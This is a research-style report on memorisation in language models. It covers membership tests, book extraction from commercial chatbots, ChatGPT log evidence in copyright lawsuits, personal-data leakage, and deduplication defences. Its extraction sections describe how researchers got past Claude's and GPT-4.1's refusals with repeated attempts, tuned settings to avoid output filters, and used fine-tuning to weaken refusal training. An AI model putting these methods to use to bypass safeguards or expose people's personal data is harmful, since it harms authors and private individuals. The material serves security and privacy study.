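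A test's false-positive rate on other unseen texts may not show how likely it is to be wrong about a particular text. Suppose a test classifies text as training data if the model gives it a low loss. Suppose also that, because of chance events in training, half of all models that never saw a certain article would still give it a low loss. The test would be wrong about the article for half of these models. But if the model being tested gave every other unseen text a high loss, the measured false-positive rate would be zero.

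Choosing comparison text carefully can create other problems. An investigator could compare a newspaper's articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, but the developer may have last collected that newspaper a year before the cutoff. In that case, none of the tested articles were in the training data, even if many older ones were.

Comparing a text with its unpublished drafts, as in dataset inference, avoids the difference in dates. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and once it is published, other web pages start to discuss it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles, and the test would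 falsely indicate that it had trained on the books.

The OLMo experiment shows that an investigator can approximate the missing comparison if the developer has published the training data and recipe. A model trained on the same data in a different order recovered 92% of the twin's advantage over guessing. This answers the objection for fully open models, where anyone can already search the training data, but not for ChatGPT or Gemini. Supporters of dataset inference can also point to its clean record on the Pile, but that record covers only one family of models, whose creators had set aside a proper comparison group. Still, the large gains on unseen arXiv papers suggest that the objection matters in practice.

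Exact membership may also not be the right thing to prove. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag close neighbours of a training example as members, and warned that a defendant could use this to discredit the attacks in court. Duan and colleagues found the opposite weakness in attacks on language models. After they replaced one random token in passages from the training data, the raw-loss test flagged none of the altered passages, although they were nearly identical to the originals. A person worried about a leaked letter would want a test that ignored such changes, but an author suing over a particular edition might not.

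Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as evidence that a text was in the training data, if the output is long and distinctive and the prompt doesn't give it away. The matched comparison described in the previous section is one way to check this. If a published text contains no marker and nobody can extract it, a membership score may justify asking a developer for its training records, but the score cannot replace those records.

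## Attacks on commercial chatbots and searches of their conversation logs

Authors and publishers suing OpenAI have looked for stronger evidence than a membership score. Their experts tried to make OpenAI's models recite particular articles and books, and experts for both sides searched millions of real ChatGPT conversations for copied passages. Determined testers have recovered almost all of a novel from one commercial model, but in the conversation logs, which show what ordinary users received, OpenAI's expert found only about one copied passage of news per million conversations.

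### Making ChatGPT stop acting as an assistant

The usual prefix test rarely works on a chatbot because it tends to reply to an opening passage instead of continuing it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that a simple, repetitive request made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT stop behaving as an assistant and produce long stretches of unrelated text, some of it training data.

With about $200 of queries, researchers recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages. As with the open-weight models, they counted only passages that matched their collection of web text, so the true number may be higher. According to *Extracting books from production language models*, the longest passage had just over 4,000 characters (about two printed pages).

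The request was unrelated to the text the model produced, so the attacker could not choose what to recover. The attack therefore raises serious concerns about private text in the training data, but it is a poor way to obtain a particular book.

### Novels from four commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* describes a more targeted attack that Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues carried out in August and September 2025. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through the companies' APIs. They supplied only a short opening from each book, usually a sentence or two, so the rest had to come from the model.

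Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, and overcoming their safeguards took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1 in the runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers also adjusted the settings for each product, partly to avoid its output filters.

The researchers counted only long passages that appeared in the same order as in the book. They joined matching stretches separated by a few words, then discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

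| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost after the first successful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4.0% understates how much the model had memorised.

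*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, choosing most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of their text. Most runs on books still in copyright recovered no more than 10% of the book. Claude produced over 94% of three other books: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The researchers did not proceed with *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan, because none of the four models continued its text closely enough.

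A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same novel, although it wrote scenes with the book's characters and events in different words. The same distinction between learning a story and memorizing its sentences arose with *Sandman Slim*.

As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ends, and all four models failed at the first step. One book is a weaker control than the matched comparison described earlier, but that matters less here because predictability can't plausibly explain thousands of words of near-verbatim text after a prompt of one or two sentences.

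The figures cannot be used to rank the four products, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. They notified the companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended, the method still worked on some of the systems, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. Providers can replace a model or change a filter at any time, so these percentages do not show how much someone could extract from the chatbots on sale in late 2026.

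### Fine-tuning as an attack

Some companies let customers fine-tune a commercial model on their own examples, which can weaken the training that makes it refuse to recite memorized text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The test is valid only if the recovered text comes from the original training data, not the customer's examples.

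Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, applied the idea to 81 copyrighted books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of the books. The longest passages reproduced by the fine-tuned models exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, which they must have memorized before fine-tuning.

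The paper's best-known result, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. That figure counts every run of five or more matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt of a few hundred words. Matches this short should be compared with results for unseen books, but the researchers did not run the procedure on any book published after the models' training.

Cooper, who also worked on the study of four commercial models, adds that the prompts may reveal some of the text. Each summary is about half as long as the excerpt and follows its order of events, so a model can sometimes rebuild a short phrase from the words in the summary. The researchers removed only matches that shared five consecutive words with the prompt.

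One of the paper's tests suggests that the missing comparison matters. After fine-tuning on computer-generated stories, GPT-4o's output still covered 19.4% of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Liu and colleagues treated this condition as producing very little extraction, but in a main experiment they would have counted the same percentage as extraction of almost a fifth of the book.

Longer runs of matching words are stronger evidence of memorisation. In the experiments across authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But runs of more than 50 words in GPT-4o's outputs covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Liu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that GPT-4o memorised much of *Coraline*, but much less evidence for most of the other books.

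Even when it produces good results, the method is an impractical way to pirate a book. The attacker needs the book to write the summaries and to put the recovered pieces in order. Cooper estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

### What the searches of ChatGPT logs found

In the New York lawsuits consolidated in federal court, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. On 4 September 2026 it asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial, based partly on its expert's findings from that sample. The expert's figures come from a party to the case, and much of the underlying evidence is not public.

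According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying from the publishers' articles. In a separate brief about books, OpenAI (2026) reported 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages from the authors' 212 books, among the 95 million answers in the same conversations. OpenAI also listed the rates that its opponents' experts had calculated:

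| Expert for | Works searched for | Reported result | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News articles | 24 in 20 million conversations | 1.2 |
| The New York Times and Daily News | News articles | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | News articles | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | News articles | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | News articles | 0.000002% | 0.02 |
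| OpenAI | Books | 14 in 20 million conversations | 0.7 |
| The authors | Books | 31 in 108 million conversations | 0.3 |

The experts did not all count in the same way. At The Intercept's rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than half a case on average, so its expert must have used a larger sample or counted something else, such as individual answers. The counts are also small, so chance could affect them noticeably. If the 20 million conversations were a random sample, finding 24 cases would be consistent with a true average of about 15 to 36 cases per sample of that size.

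Most of the passages were short. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. The longest news passages the publishers' experts found had 29 and 43 words. Many of the passages would fall below the 50-token minimum that researchers use for extraction. A match also does not show where the text came from, because a user may have pasted it into the conversation or ChatGPT may have fetched it from the web.

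OpenAI adds that none of the 14 passages made up more than 0.017% of a book. This is hard to reconcile with the longest passage, which is 122 words. A book would need about 718,000 words, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*, for that passage to be 0.017% of it.

OpenAI says the authors suing it have admitted that ChatGPT does not provide even excerpts of their books. In their brief, the Class Plaintiffs (2026), as these authors call themselves, assert that the models do reproduce their work for users, but they had to black out almost all of the supporting passage in the public version. They also quote an OpenAI presentation, according to which the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate". That is a fair, if informal, description of the training loss, but it is not evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces a book.

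OpenAI's percentages are averages over every kind of conversation, including requests for recipes, homework help and computer code. Few of these conversations would lead a model to recite a novel or a news report. If users asked for the wording of an article in one conversation in 10,000, the sample would contain 2,000 such requests. If all 24 copied passages came from those requests, the rate would be 1.2%. The published figures do not include the rate among people trying to obtain a text, which would be more useful.

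### Forcing the models to recite

The experts also prompted the models themselves. In one study, OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. This is reassuring about common requests, but the sample is too small to confirm a rate of one in a million. Even if every output were an independent test, zero cases in 68,000 would rule out only rates above roughly one in 23,000 at 95% confidence.

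In a second study, the same expert tried to force the models to recite 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets. After more than 9,400 prompts, the models reproduced an average of 2.3% of the content. If the articles were equally long, that average could mean about a sentence from each, or 44% of one article and nothing from the rest.

The publishers' experts worked on a far larger scale, using more than 250 million prompts, according to OpenAI. It says some went to models that were never public and some used settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot change. The experts obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles at issue for those publishers, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each one. OpenAI presents these results as proof that copying is rare even under extreme testing, but in an archive of a million articles, 2.6% would be 26,000 articles.

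For the books, the authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts, almost all of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue word for word. The longest continuous passage it reproduced was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the novel, which is relevant to whether ChatGPT could replace the book but not to whether the model memorised the passage. At the usual ratio of about four tokens to three words, the passage is about 50 times the research minimum, so chance cannot explain it.

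These studies covered OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both released in 2024. They did not cover GPT-4.1, from which Ahmed and colleagues recovered part of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, or any later OpenAI model.

### The dispute over the 20 million conversations

The publishers say the sample is not representative. In a motion of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on it. They also asked the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying of their work.

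They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after *The New York Times* sued in December 2023, including chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. They say it also compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. When OpenAI assembled the sample, it replaced more than a million selected conversations that had since been deleted, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Elsewhere, the motion gives the total as more than two million, or 10% of the sample, which is somewhat higher than the sum of those two figures.

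According to the publishers, the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question. This shortage could hide copying that matters to a newspaper, because ChatGPT can repeat an article it has just retrieved. The shortage matters much less for estimating how often the model recites from memory.

The replacements alone are unlikely to have hidden a high rate of copying. If two million conversations were replaced and the true rate for news was one in 100,000, about eight times what OpenAI's expert reported, the missing conversations would have to contain about 178 cases. That is one in 11,000, more than 70 times the rate in the rest of the sample. The earlier deletions are harder to assess, because users may be more likely to delete certain kinds of conversation and nobody can now check whether those contained more copied text.

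The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. OpenAI had said it had no system for finding particular content in its logs and that building one would be slow and expensive. But the publishers say it had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023, with identifying details removed, and had built tools to test for copying. By their account, OpenAI replied that those conversations came from "the same universe of conversation data" as the sample. OpenAI also objected to handing over conversations, citing cost and users' privacy.

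The court has ruled against OpenAI on several related points, according to the same motion. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to stop deleting logs and later ordered it to hand over the sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the second order in January 2026. Wang called OpenAI's first version, which contained 19 billion redactions, "unusable", and OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions later that month. Wang also found that objections during the questioning of an OpenAI witness had obstructed a fair examination. These rulings support the complaint that OpenAI made the evidence hard to obtain, but they do not settle whether the sample gives a misleading rate.

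OpenAI has continued to rely on the sample, repeating the figure of 24 cases in a brief of 23 October. The court had not ruled on the brief's arguments as of 24 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In September, Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reported that Stein would probably decide in the coming months whether the case should go to trial in 2027.

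### Copying in answers to ordinary requests

The experts in the lawsuits searched only for their clients' or opponents' works. Aerni, Rando and colleagues measured copying more broadly in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) by comparing chatbots' answers to harmless requests, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, with text from the web as a whole.

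For some kinds of request, up to about 15% of the text in the answers consisted of snippets that appeared word for word on the web. In the worst cases, the entire answer appeared online. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped with the web far less. Asking the models to be original reduced the average overlap but did not reliably prevent the worst cases.

This 15% does not contradict the rate of one in a million, because the two figures measure very different things. Aerni and colleagues counted snippets of as few as 50 characters, about eight or nine English words, from anywhere on the web. Many such snippets are stock phrases rather than memorised passages. People use stock phrases too, so the comparison with human writers is more informative. It suggests that chatbots reuse existing wording more than people do, even when nobody is trying to make them copy.

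### From one user to a billion

If a copied passage appears in a fraction r of conversations, the expected number of cases in N conversations is

r × N

OpenAI's result for news gives an r of 1.2 in a million. Someone who starts ten conversations a day, or 3,650 a year, would have about a 0.4% chance each year of receiving a passage from one of the publishers' articles, and would wait more than 200 years on average for the first one.

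N is very large for OpenAI, which says that more than a billion people use its models. If they had one billion ChatGPT conversations a day, the same rate would produce about 1,200 copied news passages a day, or roughly 440,000 a year. The rate for books would add about 700 a day. At the news rate, the ten billion or more old conversations that the publishers say OpenAI compressed would contain about 12,000 copied news passages.

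The daily totals depend on newer models copying as often as the older ones in the sample, which nobody has shown. They also cover only the works of the people and companies suing OpenAI, so the total for all memorised text would be higher.

The harm from reproduced text depends on what the text is. Thousands of 30-word fragments, scattered over many articles and users, are a poor substitute for a newspaper, but disclosing a ten-digit private telephone number once to the wrong person could be enough to cause harm. The experts in these lawsuits searched for articles and books, so the low rates they found are not evidence of how often ChatGPT reveals personal details.

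## Recovering personal information

A telephone number is only a few tokens long, so tests that look for fifty matching tokens cannot detect one. Personal details also tend to be rare in the training data, and most do little harm until someone connects them with the right person. Ten digits in a chatbot's answer may be a private number that the model has memorized, a company's switchboard number, or a made-up number that happens to match a real one.

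A model sometimes outputs a person's details in the middle of unrelated text, as GPT-2 did with a few people's contact information. This can harm that person, but it doesn't help an attacker who is looking for someone in particular. For an attacker to get a particular person's phone number, the model must have stored both the number and whose it is.

A model can also infer a trait it has never stored. If someone writes about night shifts on a ward and a tram stop in Melbourne, a model can guess that they are a nurse living in Australia, even if its training data contained nothing about them. A correct guess can still invade someone's privacy, but removing that person's records from the training data would not prevent it. Experiments on leakage therefore need a control for how often a model, or a simple rule, would guess correctly without having stored anything about the person.

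### E-mail addresses in pretraining data

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge general collection of text. One such collection, the Pile, includes the Enron e-mails, so models pretrained on it have processed thousands of real e-mail addresses. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tried to recover 3,238 of these addresses from GPT-Neo models. They left out Enron's own addresses, which anyone can build from a first name and a surname.

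The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, produced 8.8% of the e-mail addresses when given the 200 tokens that came before each one in the training data. An attacker who knows only a name does not have that text. With three of the four prompts that gave only the name, the model got at most one address right each time. With the fourth, which imitated the header of an e-mail, it got 40 right, or 1.2%. Some of this was real recall, because the same prompt recovered only 0.19% of addresses that were not in the training data.

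The model's success rate at recovering email addresses rose to 37% when the prompt also included the domain (the part after the @ sign) and five examples of names with their addresses. But a simple rule that copied the most common pattern in the examples, such as an initial followed by a surname, succeeded 47% of the time, and an attacker could use that rule without a model.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, looked for the same problem in 32 languages. They used mGPT, a family of multilingual models with public training data, and supplied the 100 tokens before each detail. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the telephone numbers. The researchers then measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained. In simplified form,

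overlap = longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer / length of the answer

If a prompt contains the fax number 555-0142 and the answer is 555-0143, they share six consecutive digits out of seven, an overlap of 0.86. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses the model completed and 0.50 for those it missed. For telephone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the overlap was below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language. Prompts built around a person's name recovered 0.06% of addresses and less than 0.01% of telephone numbers.

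Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies mostly measured pattern completion. Their results support this for the models they tested, but their filter also excludes some real memorisation. A prompt for jane.smith@example.org will usually contain the name Jane Smith, and that overlap does not show whether the model recalled the address or built it from the name. Huang and colleagues distinguish the two better by using unseen addresses as a comparison, and they found a small amount of recall.

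Repetition mattered here too. The addresses that GPT-Neo recovered from 200 tokens of context appeared a median of 30 times in the data, compared with 6 for the whole set of addresses.

### Hospital notes and fill-in-the-blank models

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Hospitals and researchers have trained versions of it on patients' notes and may want to share these models. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested whether that would be safe. They gave every patient in an anonymised database an invented name, trained BERT on the notes, and tried to recover the diagnoses of the 27,906 patients whose names appeared in the notes.

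For each patient, researchers ranked thousands of diagnoses by the probability BERT assigned to each one in a blank after the patient's name. This ranking had an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is random guessing. Ranking the diagnoses by how common they were in the database, without using the name, gave 0.93. A model trained on sentences that only stated a patient's name and condition reached just 0.78 on a second list of conditions, where the frequency ranking again scored 0.93. A separate classifier, trained to read diagnoses from BERT's internal representations, did slightly better when the researchers removed the name.

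Lehman and colleagues also made BERT generate text, but they call the results inconclusive. For a BERT trained on the notes, 23.5% of the generated sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition gave a condition the patient really had, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary BERT that had never processed the notes. That difference might suggest leakage, but the figure was only 4.2% for a version trained with the patient's name in front of every sentence, which should have learned the links between names and conditions best.

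The study is fairly reassuring about simple attacks on this kind of model. It is weaker evidence about other hospitals, because only 0.3% of the sentences in the notes it used mentioned a patient's surname.

A fill-in-the-blank model can use a whole sentence to predict a missing name, which ought to make it easier to attack. But companies mostly use models like BERT to sort or label text, so outsiders may never see the words it predicts. A next-token model writes text for its users and can output a stored detail without being asked. Its weakness, for an attacker, is that it predicts a missing name only from the text before it. The attacker can get round this by inserting candidate names and choosing the name C that maximises

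p(text before the blank, C, text after the blank)

If the text before the blank makes Anna four times as likely as Omar, but the rest of the sentence is ten times as likely after Omar as after Anna, then Omar is 2.5 times as likely as Anna to fill the blank.

### Small collections and repeated training

The highest recovery rates come from models that researchers fine-tuned on a small collection, usually in several passes. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on European human-rights cases, Enron e-mails and reviews of healthcare providers. They tested three attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The first knew nothing about the data and collected personal details from about four million tokens of output. The second had passages with the personal details blanked out, and the third also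 had a list of candidates that included the right answer.

| Attack on GPT-2 Large | Court cases | Enron e-mails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that appeared in free output | 23.0% | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| Blanked-out names, no list | 18.3% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Blanked-out details, 100 candidates | 70.1% | 50.5% | 28.3% |
| Blanked-out details, 500 candidates | 51.0% | 34.1% | 15.6% |

Even details that occurred only once in the training data sometimes leaked. Differentially private training sharply reduced all of these leakage rates. The researchers suggest that an attacker could be confident that details in the free output were real, but only 30% of those from the court-case model were in its training data, so someone who assumed that a name there came from a case file would probably be wrong.

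Lukas and colleagues excluded details that GPT-2 could produce or predict before fine-tuning. This removes celebrities and names that can be inferred from the prompt, but it does not fully rule out guessing, because the model also learns about the subject during fine-tuning. A model trained on thousands of judgments may assign higher probability to Turkish names in cases against Turkey, which alone could eliminate most of a list of 100 candidates. Testing the model on blanked-out passages from cases it had not trained on would have shown how much this helped.

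Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, recovered blanked-out details from newer models. They asked the model to rewrite a passage with the gaps filled, repeated this 40 times to collect candidates, and ranked the candidates by the model's loss, adjusted for its loss before fine-tuning. With models fine-tuned for three passes over collections of 1,500 to 4,000 texts, the top candidate was right for 11% to 33% of the details, roughly twice the rate of earlier methods.

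The personal details included names, dates and places. The attack did best on places, where an attacker can often succeed by naming a large city. The improvement over older attacks is convincing, but the paper does not report how often the models would have been right before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show what share of the correct answers the models had stored.

Wang and Asokan, whose diffusion models also fill gaps using the text on both sides, did test their model before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B for five passes over 10,000 Enron messages and blanked out only the personal details for it to fill in. Fine-tuning raised its success rate from 1.4% to 40.5% for e-mail addresses and from 0.3% to 28.9% for telephone numbers. They take this as proof that the model was recalling training text. This is persuasive for telephone numbers but less so for e-mail addresses, because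 fine-tuning on Enron's mail also teaches a model how Enron builds its addresses.

The experiment allows a rough comparison with Llama 2 7B, a next-token model fine-tuned on the same messages. Given only the text before each address, Llama recovered 35.9% of the addresses and LLaDA recovered 16.3%. When Llama generated 16 candidates and used the text after the address to choose among them, it recovered 49.9%, still more than LLaDA's best result. LLaDA's results show that a fill-in-the-blank model can leak personal information, even though the attacks on BERT failed.

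Real names and e-mails create another difficulty, since a model may have learned them in pretraining. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, avoided it by adding invented people to real medical and legal questions from Reddit. They placed the details in the assistant's replies, because chat training usually computes the loss only on those. To reduce the effect of common answers, they scored candidate cities and birth dates as

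score = log p(candidate after a prompt about the person) − log p(candidate after a general prompt)

If a model gives Chicago a probability of 5% for the target and 4% for people in general, Chicago scores 0.22. A smaller city with a probability of 1% for the target and 0.1% for people in general scores 2.3, so it ranks higher.

An attacker who knew only the name of someone in the medical data, and could make 50 guesses, found 15.9% of e-mail addresses, 15.7% of home cities and 0.19% of birth dates. The birth date result is no better than chance, since 50 random guesses would succeed 0.23% of the time if birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years. The e-mail and city figures overstate what the model had stored, because e-mail addresses can often be guessed from names and a list of 50 American cities would include some people's home cities. Furukawa and Oprea also attacked the model before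 fine-tuning, to separate such guesses from leakage. They found that even limited knowledge about the target could substantially increase the attacker's success.

Fine-tuning can also make an attack on older data look more successful than it is. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) used further fine-tuning to raise a model's recovery of 757 Enron addresses from 27.0% to 77.7%. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples generated by the model itself reached 66.7%. On random pairings that no naming pattern could explain, the attack recovered only 2%, although the model had once memorised 95% of them. Much of the gain on real addresses may therefore come from the model learning how people form addresses.

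Telephone numbers and other arbitrary strings give the clearest evidence of memorization, because a model can't infer them from a name. Small fine-tuned models reproduce them at worrying rates when the attacker has the surrounding text. Controlled studies of pretrained models have found that attackers can recover very few of them from a name alone, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading chatbots are likely to have far more.

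### Whether the weights are personal data

If a model's weights count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people could demand to access their data in the model, or to have it corrected or deleted. Anyone who stored a copy of an open-weight model could also have legal duties to those people.

The data protection authority of Hamburg argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. Its main reason was that training splits names into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships between fragments, and no fragment identifies anyone. The authority knew about extraction attacks but doubted that they were practical enough to change this conclusion. In its view, people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and developers must still obey the law when they train on personal data.

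The argument about fragments is weak. A telephone directory identifies people even though no single letter in it does, and Carlini and colleagues recovered complete secrets from a model's weights after planting numbers in its training data. The argument that extraction may be impractical is better, at least for pretrained models.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said they should judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Authorities must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board relied on research showing that attacks can recover training data, and it expects developers to test their models against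 such attacks and document the results.

The answer therefore depends on the model. GPT-2 fine-tuned on court cases would probably fail. A large pretrained model is harder to judge, because even when the average recovery rate is low, the risk can be high for the few people whose details appear hundreds of times in the training data.

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a policy brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) argues that a model's weights encode probabilities rather than store records. He argues that word-for-word memorisation is rare and mostly affects repeated text, and that a statement such as "John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago" may be a guess based on a common name, a common job and a large city. He also points out that US privacy laws generally penalise the disclosure or misuse of information, so the weights alone would not break them. This does not settle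 whether the weights would break EU law, which also covers the storage of personal data.

Some of Stout's evidence is also weaker than he suggests. He counts the 604 memorised samples from GPT-2 as a rate of 0.1% among 600,000 outputs, although the researchers had checked only 1,800 of them. He also lists telephone numbers among highly predictable text, but a random ten-digit number carries about 33 bits of information, so a model that gives the right one has either stored it or copied it from the prompt. His claim that models are unlikely to repeat a private person's details that appeared only once on the web is better supported, though the fine-tuned GPT-2 models did repeat such details.

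The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has also been preparing guidance. According to *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), a draft expert report was on course for adoption in November 2026. The draft cites findings that certain trigger words made a model emit memorised data up to 164 times as often as a neutral word did, and that extracting e-mail signatures cost about $200. This matches the cost of the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, which could expose people's details but did not let the attacker choose whose.

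False statements that a model invents about people raise a different legal problem. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb objected that ChatGPT gives false information about people and that OpenAI cannot correct it. Stout treats such cases as closer to defamation than to a data leak. Deleting a record from the training data may not help, because the data may never have contained one.

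## Trials of defences

A developer can try to prevent leaks before training by cleaning the data, during training by changing how the model learns, and after training by restricting its output or trying to remove what it has stored. Measures taken before or during training require a new training run, so developers often have only the later ones for a model already in use.

### Removing repeated text

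Models mostly recite text that occurs many times, so deleting the extra copies is an obvious first step. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) built two tools for this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One finds passages of at least 50 tokens that appear word for word more than once and deletes the repeats. It sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other. The other tool compares whole documents. It estimates how many five-word runs two documents share, then checks the likely matches more closely and treats them as duplicates if they are more than 80% similar.

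Lee and colleagues tested both deduplication methods on C4, a large public collection of web pages. Its creators had already removed many duplicates, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of C4, generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt, and counted the tokens in stretches of 50 or more copied from the training data.

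| Training data | Output copied, one pass | Output copied, two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) ran the GPT-2 attack on two of these models. A million samples from the original model contained 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from the training data. A million from the model trained without repeated passages contained 68,090, about one-twentieth as many. In other models, they found that a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, which explains why deleting copies reduces recitation so much.

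Deduplication, which deletes repeated passages, shortened C4 by about 7%, and models trained on the shorter version predicted new text at least as well as those trained on the original. Lee and colleagues mention possible drawbacks that they did not measure. For example, the text that credits a quotation to its author is often repeated too, so deduplication might lead a model to learn the quotation without the credit.

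### Copies that deduplication misses

Deduplication works less well for the most widely copied text. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models and sorted passages by how often they occurred in the original C4. Deduplication helped only with passages that had up to about 100 copies. Passages with at least 408 copies remained significantly easier to extract than the rest, probably because the tools had missed some near-copies.

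The settings of the document tool show how this can happen. If s is the share of five-word runs that two documents have in common, the tool picks them out as a possible match with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The near-duplicate tool has a 99.5% chance of matching two documents that share 80% of their runs of words, but the chance falls to about 30% when they share 70% and to less than 2% when they share 60%. Two 1,000-word book reviews that quote the same 100 words share only about 5% of their runs, so the tool will practically never match them. The passage tool can find the quotation only if at least 50 tokens in a row are identical. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities, dates and number of flights.

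These small differences hardly reduce memorisation. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token sequences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on them. For sequences with ten exact copies, a membership test had an AUC of 0.90. When the researchers changed four tokens in each extra copy, the AUC was still 0.87, compared with 0.59 for sequences that occurred only once. They could also spread the four changes so that a search for 50-token matches would probably miss the copies. The experiment measured membership, not recitation, but it shows that near-copies reinforce each other. In the Pile, almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one near-copy differing by four tokens or fewer.

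The size of web datasets is another obstacle to deduplication. *GneissWeb* (2025), a recipe for preparing web text, splits each web crawl into parts and deduplicates each part separately, keeping the first copy it finds. A passage that occurs in 1,000 parts would therefore still have 1,000 copies.

Deduplication also does not protect a secret that occurs only once. Lee and colleagues say that bank passwords and medical records should never be in the training data.

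### Limiting what one example can change

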